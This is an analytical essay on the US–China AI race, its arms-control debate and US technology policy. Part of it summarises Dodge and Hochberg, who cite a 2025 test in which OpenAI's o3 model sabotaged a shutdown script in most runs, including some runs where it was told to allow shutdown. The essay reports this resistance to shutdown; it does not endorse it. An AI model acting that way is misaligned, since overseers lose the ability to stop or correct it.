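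Herman's suspicion of big companies that ask for rules applies to Amodei too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed his plan, and that Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed it. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself, but he doesn't want it left alone either, and calls an outright race between a few unencumbered companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". If the risk is that incumbents will write the rules, keeping them from doing so is a better response than having no rules.

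Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world. If regulation harmed innovation as badly as Herman expects, he would have much less reason to fear China.

### Whether anyone can win

Herman describes the competition as a question of "which nation wins this struggle". Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, rejects that view. The Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", and holds that neither country can achieve true dominance.

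Herman thinks the Cold War would have ended very differently if Americans had lost their nerve over nuclear technology. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, would reply that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He argues that rivals would copy AGI as they copied the atomic bomb. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, well below Wang's estimate, and thinks the countries that use AI most widely will gain most from it.

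He also doubts that a short lead helps the armed forces much. Approving a model for secret military work can take more than a year, and planners of the Iran campaign reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude. The race also makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate against dangers they both face, such as terrorists misusing AI or a military conflict escalating. Graylin fears that a strategy built on the wrong diagnosis could bring results "far worse than the threat it purports to address".

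Bauschard adds that winning also carries a danger. If Beijing believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, it might act first by attacking Taiwan or disrupting the American AI effort.

These are good objections to the claim that a victory would be permanent, but Herman's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Bauschard accepts that even a temporary advantage could be serious if, for example, it let China carry out cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. And if AI increasingly builds its own successors, as Amodei says, a short lead might grow before rivals can copy the leading systems. Graylin's evidence comes mostly from a period when rivals could copy them quickly.

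### The case against arms control

Herman spends little time on why international limits would fail. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, makes that case in full. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty would bind only one side. American courts would enforce it at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements as precedents. China is also behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. Inspectors could not tell who was cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief and help design a protein. They would rather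 deny China chips and the tools to make them, and go "as quickly as possible".

Their case does not depend on Herman's claim that AGI is a fantasy, so he could drop that claim and still oppose a treaty. They cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. They call the scenarios contrived but accept that AI is starting to act to protect itself. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this evidence and the argument about inspections.

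Dodge and Hochberg's argument is weakest on verification. They say that inspectors cannot count computing capacity, but their own policy requires governments to track chips closely enough to keep them out of China. They admit that current controls leak, through smuggling and through Chinese customers renting chips abroad. Better tracking would stop some of those leaks and make a limit on large training runs easier to check. It would not catch everything, and China would have to let inspectors in, so their doubts about a treaty are reasonable. But "almost impossible" is too strong, given that they think chip controls can work.

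### A small game

A simple game, which is not Herman's and uses invented numbers, shows how much depends on the risk of losing control of AI. The United States and China each choose to race or hold back. A country does best if it races alone and worst if it alone holds back. The third column gives the expected harm to each country from losing control of AI, which is the probability of losing control multiplied by the damage.

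| Outcome | Payoffs ignoring control risk (US, China) | Expected cost to each | Payoffs after the cost (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Only the US races | 4, 1 | 1.5 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| Only China races | 1, 4 | 1.5 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |

Without the control risk, Herman is right that the United States should race. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

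Once the cost is included, each country does best by matching the other. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and only 2.5 by racing. If China races, it gets 0 by racing and −0.5 by holding back. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. If *p* is the probability that China will hold back, the United States should hold back when:

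3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p*, which means *p* > 0.5

So it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that China will hold back, and this is where trust and verification matter.

Herman has to assume that the risk is small compared with what a lead is worth, though not that it is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, and if two countries racing does only slightly more harm than one, racing remains the better choice as long as the harm from one country racing is below 1, the extra payoff from racing alone. The Tablet essay supports his assumption only by calling the danger a fantasy.

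Graylin also proposes the Stag Hunt, but he treats superintelligence as the stag. That doesn't quite work, because one country might build superintelligence alone, whereas restraint requires both countries.

The game also shows how Herman could accept the control risk and still be right. If Washington takes that risk into account and Beijing ignores it, China will race whatever the United States does, and the best American response is to race too. His argument therefore depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe about the risk.

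### Whether Beijing would accept limits

Chinese officials take the risk of AI escaping human control more seriously than Herman's account suggests. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) describes an official safety framework that warns of AI accelerating its own development. Thorbecke also calls on both countries to slow the race.

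The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan says no country can manage such risks alone, and blames unilateral export controls, plainly meaning America's, for destroying the trust that cooperation needs.

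jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who had called the 2017 plan a wish list, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. A follow-up, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), calls for red lines and permanent human control over AI. It proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and letting each country choose how to regulate AI. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are continuing to develop AI. Zhipu, a leading lab, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

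Talks between the two governments have produced modest results. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on risks and benefits in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*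 (2026).

After Trump met Xi on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. Herman might have seen room for such an agreement, because his Commentary essay mentions Chinese military fears that AI could speed up a nuclear confrontation. The competition continued after the agreement. Washington tightened its chip controls that week, and Bessent still wanted American labs to keep their lead.

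So Herman was too quick to dismiss any agreement with Beijing. But neither the incident channel nor the promise about military decisions limits how powerful a model either country may train, and he called that kind of limit illusory.

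## What he wants the United States to do

Herman believes no treaty will hold China back, so he thinks the United States has to build faster. He wants the federal government to set goals and provide money while private companies do most of the work. He has applied this idea to quantum computing, scientific education and alliances, but is much vaguer about AI itself.

### The war-production model

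Herman takes his models from American history. In National Review in 2018, he attributed victory in the Second World War and the Cold War to "the right combination of public and private efforts". His main example was the Arsenal of Democracy, the wartime conversion of American industry to making arms. His preferred model for quantum computing is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

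In his 2021 sequel he argued that China was winning because it had copied this method, investing in military technologies that then transformed the wider economy. He complained that American funding depended on the budget cycle and on who controlled Congress and the White House. Yet two years later, in Tablet, Herman called AI a "bottom up and not top-down revolution" and warned that central control was China's way. A national plan that outlasts elections seems hard to reconcile with leaving the direction of AI to thousands of companies.

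As far as Herman gives an answer, he wants the state to use "public power to unleash the private sector". Washington would decide what the country needs and help pay for it, and companies would work out how to build it. He objects to officials deciding which research a company may do. He is more detailed in *Winning the Race in Quantum Computing*, a 2018 essay for American Affairs, where he proposes a national council and a strategy with priorities, timelines and a budget. He wants the government to assist companies but warns that their goals "might not fully align with national security priorities". For example, American firms were racing to build quantum computers, while most neglected the encryption that would protect people from such machines.

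That is a sensible division of labour, in which the state pays for what the market neglects. But the wartime government did much more than set goals. It stopped the production of civilian cars, rationed metals and controlled prices, and the Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret. Companies built the factories, but they had far less freedom than Herman wants AI companies to have today.

### A price for quantum computing

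Herman makes his most specific request for money in *The Computer That Could Rule the World*, his 2017 Wall Street Journal op-ed. He feared that a large quantum computer would let its owner read the world's secrets. Much of today's encryption works because computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from the product. If the product has 600 digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer find the two primes in a reasonable time.

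In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could do it, by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and divide each by 15. The remainders are:

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, ...

The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² = 49, which lies between 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the factors of 15 are 3 and 5. Some starting numbers fail, and then one tries another. For a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it quickly.

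Herman says a quantum computer is powerful because it looks at every possible solution at once. This common simplification is misleading, because reading the result gives only one answer. Shor's method works by making the wrong answers cancel out.

In the op-ed, Herman endorsed a request from the National Photonics Initiative, an alliance of optics groups, for an extra $500 million over five years for quantum research. That would have raised American government spending by half, from the $200 million a year he cited to $300 million. He wrote that China was investing about $10 billion in a single facility due to open in two and a half years, which works out to about $4 billion a year. He called for a new Manhattan Project, but the request was a sixtieth of the $30 billion that he said the original cost in today's money.

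Herman's estimates of the spending gap vary. In American Affairs, he gave the facility's budget as $11.4 billion and said China was outspending the United States by more than thirty times, though his own figures give a ratio of about 23 to one. In a later Forbes column, *What's Next For Quantum In 2021*, he put the ratio at roughly ten to one.

Congress passed a law creating the National Quantum Initiative, which Trump signed in December 2018. The law set up a federal research programme worth about $1.25 billion over five years, two and a half times the extra sum Herman had endorsed. The administration also set up a coordination office in the White House and research centres at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Herman deserves little of the credit, since Congress had held its first hearing on the idea before his op-ed appeared, but the law shows that Washington can carry out the kind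 of programme he wants. In 2018 he had written that "simply spending more money is not the answer", but his 2021 column first asked for considerably more money.

### The codes that AI weakened first

Herman expected a Chinese quantum computer that could break public encryption to shock Americans as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in 1957. The first alarm came from American AI instead. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

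The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

Herman was wrong about where the danger would come from, but much of his advice was good. In 2017 he considered protecting banks, infrastructure and security agencies as important as building a quantum computer. In 2018 he thought 2025 was too late a target for federal agencies to be ready to change their encryption. Organisations that moved early now have less to fear. He was less perceptive about the remedy. He doubted that new algorithms would protect financial data well enough and preferred to send keys using quantum physics, but the government and the two companies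 are recommending the algorithms.

The episode also supports Herman's case against pausing. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the companies also restricted access to their findings, withheld their methods and added safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. Herman hopes for this kind of voluntary cooperation, but he says little about how cautious the companies were about what they released.

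### A national strategy for AI

None of Herman's main essays on AI proposes a sum comparable to the $500 million for quantum computing. In Tablet he writes only that government spending can support research and increase America's advantage. In *Don't Let China Determine the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 National Review article, he wants America to set the technology's guardrails before China does, without saying what they should be. In the Commentary essay, he calls for an overall strategy aimed at "American AI supremacy", then admits that Americans "still don't know where we are going with AI".

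Money is also less of a problem in AI. Another $100 million a year from Washington would add little to what the big American cloud companies are spending. By Herman's own reasoning, the government should concentrate on what those companies neglect, but he does not say what that is.

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The American Mind's *How America Can Get the Edge in AI* took the plan as a sign that AI had become "the defining arena of great-power competition", which is how Herman had seen it for years. The plan also resembles his essays in treating AI as a race, relying on private companies and promising to remove regulations that slow them down. Neither the plan nor the essays set an overall budget.

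The administration's plan is far more practical than anything Herman has written on AI. It covers permits for data centres, the electricity grid, exports of American AI systems to allies and better enforcement of chip controls. Although the administration wanted to win the race as much as Herman does, its plan also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for the government to test frontier models for national-security risks.

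### Scientists and engineers

Herman also worries that America trains too few of its own scientists. In his 2018 Forbes column *America's High-Tech STEM Crisis*, he cites World Economic Forum figures of 4.7 million recent Chinese graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, about eight times the American total of 568,000. His figures work out to one graduate for every 293 people in China and one for every 573 in the United States, so the gap is much smaller relative to population.

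The totals also depend on which degrees one counts. In *America's STEM Crisis Threatens Our National Security* (American Affairs, 2019), his longer essay on the subject, Herman quotes a White House report putting China's share of the world's bachelor's degrees in science and engineering at 22 per cent and the United States' at 10 per cent, a lead of about two to one.

His column also gets figures on foreign students wrong. He took the shares for individual subjects from *Legal and Economic Case is Strong for Keeping STEM OPT* (2017), a release by the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours skilled immigration. The release covers only full-time graduate students, but Herman applied its figures to undergraduates as well. The counts in the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) show that he made the same mistake with the share of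 foreign students who study science and engineering.

| Herman's claim in Forbes | Correct figure |
|---|---|
| Foreigners are 81% of electrical engineering "majors and grad students" | 81% of full-time graduate students |
| Americans are barely 21% of the computer science student body | 21% of full-time graduate students |
| 62% of all international students are in science and engineering | 62% of international graduate students, 50% of all international students |

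Herman described these figures correctly in the 2019 essay. The difference matters because a lack of American graduate students does not mean that Americans avoid the subject, as many may take a well-paid job after a first degree. According to the National Foundation for American Policy, the number of American graduate students in computer science rose by 45 per cent between 1995 and 2015, to 12,539, while the number of foreign students grew almost sixfold, to 45,790. In electrical engineering, however, the number of Americans fell by 17 per cent.

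Herman wants to attract more Americans to critical subjects such as AI without removing the foreigners already in them. His precedent is the National Defense Education Act of 1958, Congress's response to Sputnik, which provided more than $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching. He would offer government scholarships in critical subjects, some from the Pentagon, and encourage universities to waive tuition fees. He also wants better mathematics and science teaching in schools.

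He admits this precedent is weak. He knows of "no good quantitative study" of what the 1958 Act achieved, and university enrolment was growing quickly anyway. He also blames the reforms of that period for the New Math, an abstract way of teaching arithmetic that put him off the subject in fourth grade.

The best reason to prefer American students is that defence work often requires a security clearance. ITIF (2023), a technology think tank in Washington, points out that many jobs in electrical engineering are open only to US citizens. But it also cites a National Science Foundation finding that 77 per cent of international students want to stay and work in the United States after their training. Letting more of them stay, and eventually become citizens, would produce engineers sooner than a scholarship for someone still at school.

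Herman fears that Chinese students will take their knowledge home. However, the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were. Those researchers already had careers in the United States, so the figure is weaker evidence about students who are graduating now.

Meanwhile, undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes dropped by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years these programmes lost 18 per cent of their undergraduates and 27 per cent of their graduate students. If Americans are still only about a fifth of the graduate students, the graduate decline must include many foreigners. Press coverage attributes the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming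 jobs. Scholarships will not persuade students who doubt that the degree will lead to a job. And if Parrack is right that computing power can increasingly replace researchers, the number of graduates will matter less to the race than Herman assumed in 2018.

### AUKUS and the excluded technologies

Herman does not think the United States can win alone. In his 2018 quantum essay, he proposed an alliance of countries with expertise in the field. He also reported that American researchers often shared nothing even with British and Australian colleagues because they were unsure what export rules allowed. In 2025 he returned to this problem in *The US Has a Game Changer in the Struggle for High-Tech Supremacy*, which he wrote with Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

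The "game changer" is AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2021. Its first pillar will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers joint work on AI, undersea drones, quantum technology and other advanced military systems. Herman and McCaul think Pillar 2 could bring "the greatest technological advancement since the Manhattan Project".

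Herman and McCaul blame export rules for holding back technology sharing with Australia and Britain. Congress had passed a measure, led by McCaul, to exempt the two countries from the licences that American arms exports normally need. The Biden administration then published an Excluded Technologies List of items that would still need a licence. Robertson (2024), in *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*, reported that two senior House Republicans thought the restrictions could hinder competition with China. Herman and McCaul go further and say the list was so long that it "swallowed up the exemption". They wanted Trump to trim the list immediately.

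To show the urgency, Herman and McCaul cite a finding by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) that China is ahead in 19 of 23 technologies relevant to Pillar 2. They present this as a lead in the technologies themselves, but ASPI's tracker measures research, comparing countries by their share of the most-cited 10 per cent of papers in each field. That share is a reasonable guide to who does influential research, and it may indicate who will have better technology later. It does not measure weapons or whether the armed forces can use them.

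Pillar 2 has since produced much cooperation but too little equipment. In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros argues that it has useful arrangements for joint experiments but "risks generating activity without consistently delivering operational capability". Herman and McCaul start with a list of promising technologies, whereas Barros would start with a military problem that all three countries share, check whether existing equipment or better coordination could solve it, and direct new research at the parts they can't solve. He would judge the programme partly by how long it takes to put equipment into use after the countries agree on a need.

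Shortening the list of exclusions would make sharing easier but would not solve the problem Barros describes. Shephard's *Five years on* gives the expected next priorities as combat systems, electronic warfare and payloads that all the partners can use. These aims are useful but much more modest than another Manhattan Project.

### Investment limits and chip controls

Besides building up American technology, Herman wanted Washington to keep it from China, though he discussed this only briefly, in 2018. The Trump administration was then considering a ban on purchases of important American technology companies by firms with at least 25 per cent Chinese ownership, and he thought it would help. He also approved of the decision that April to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips, and was dismayed when the administration reversed it. The cutoff had nearly crippled ZTE, which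 he took as proof of how vulnerable China still was.

That brief remark has held up better than most of Herman's forecasts, if Dan Wang is right that export controls caused China's chip shortage. But Herman hardly mentions export controls in his later essays on AI, where he puts much more emphasis on speeding up AI development in the United States.

The controls have since become much broader. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. But until recently, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule published on 19 November, is meant to close that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide Chinese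 companies with a significant volume of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that the chips will reach unauthorised users. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report what they are doing. At the same time, the department formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, which the department had never enforced.

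These measures involve the government heavily in the AI business. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and officials decide case by case which sales to allow. Herman's warnings about officials controlling the industry seem to apply here too, but he supported the early versions of this policy because they were aimed at China.
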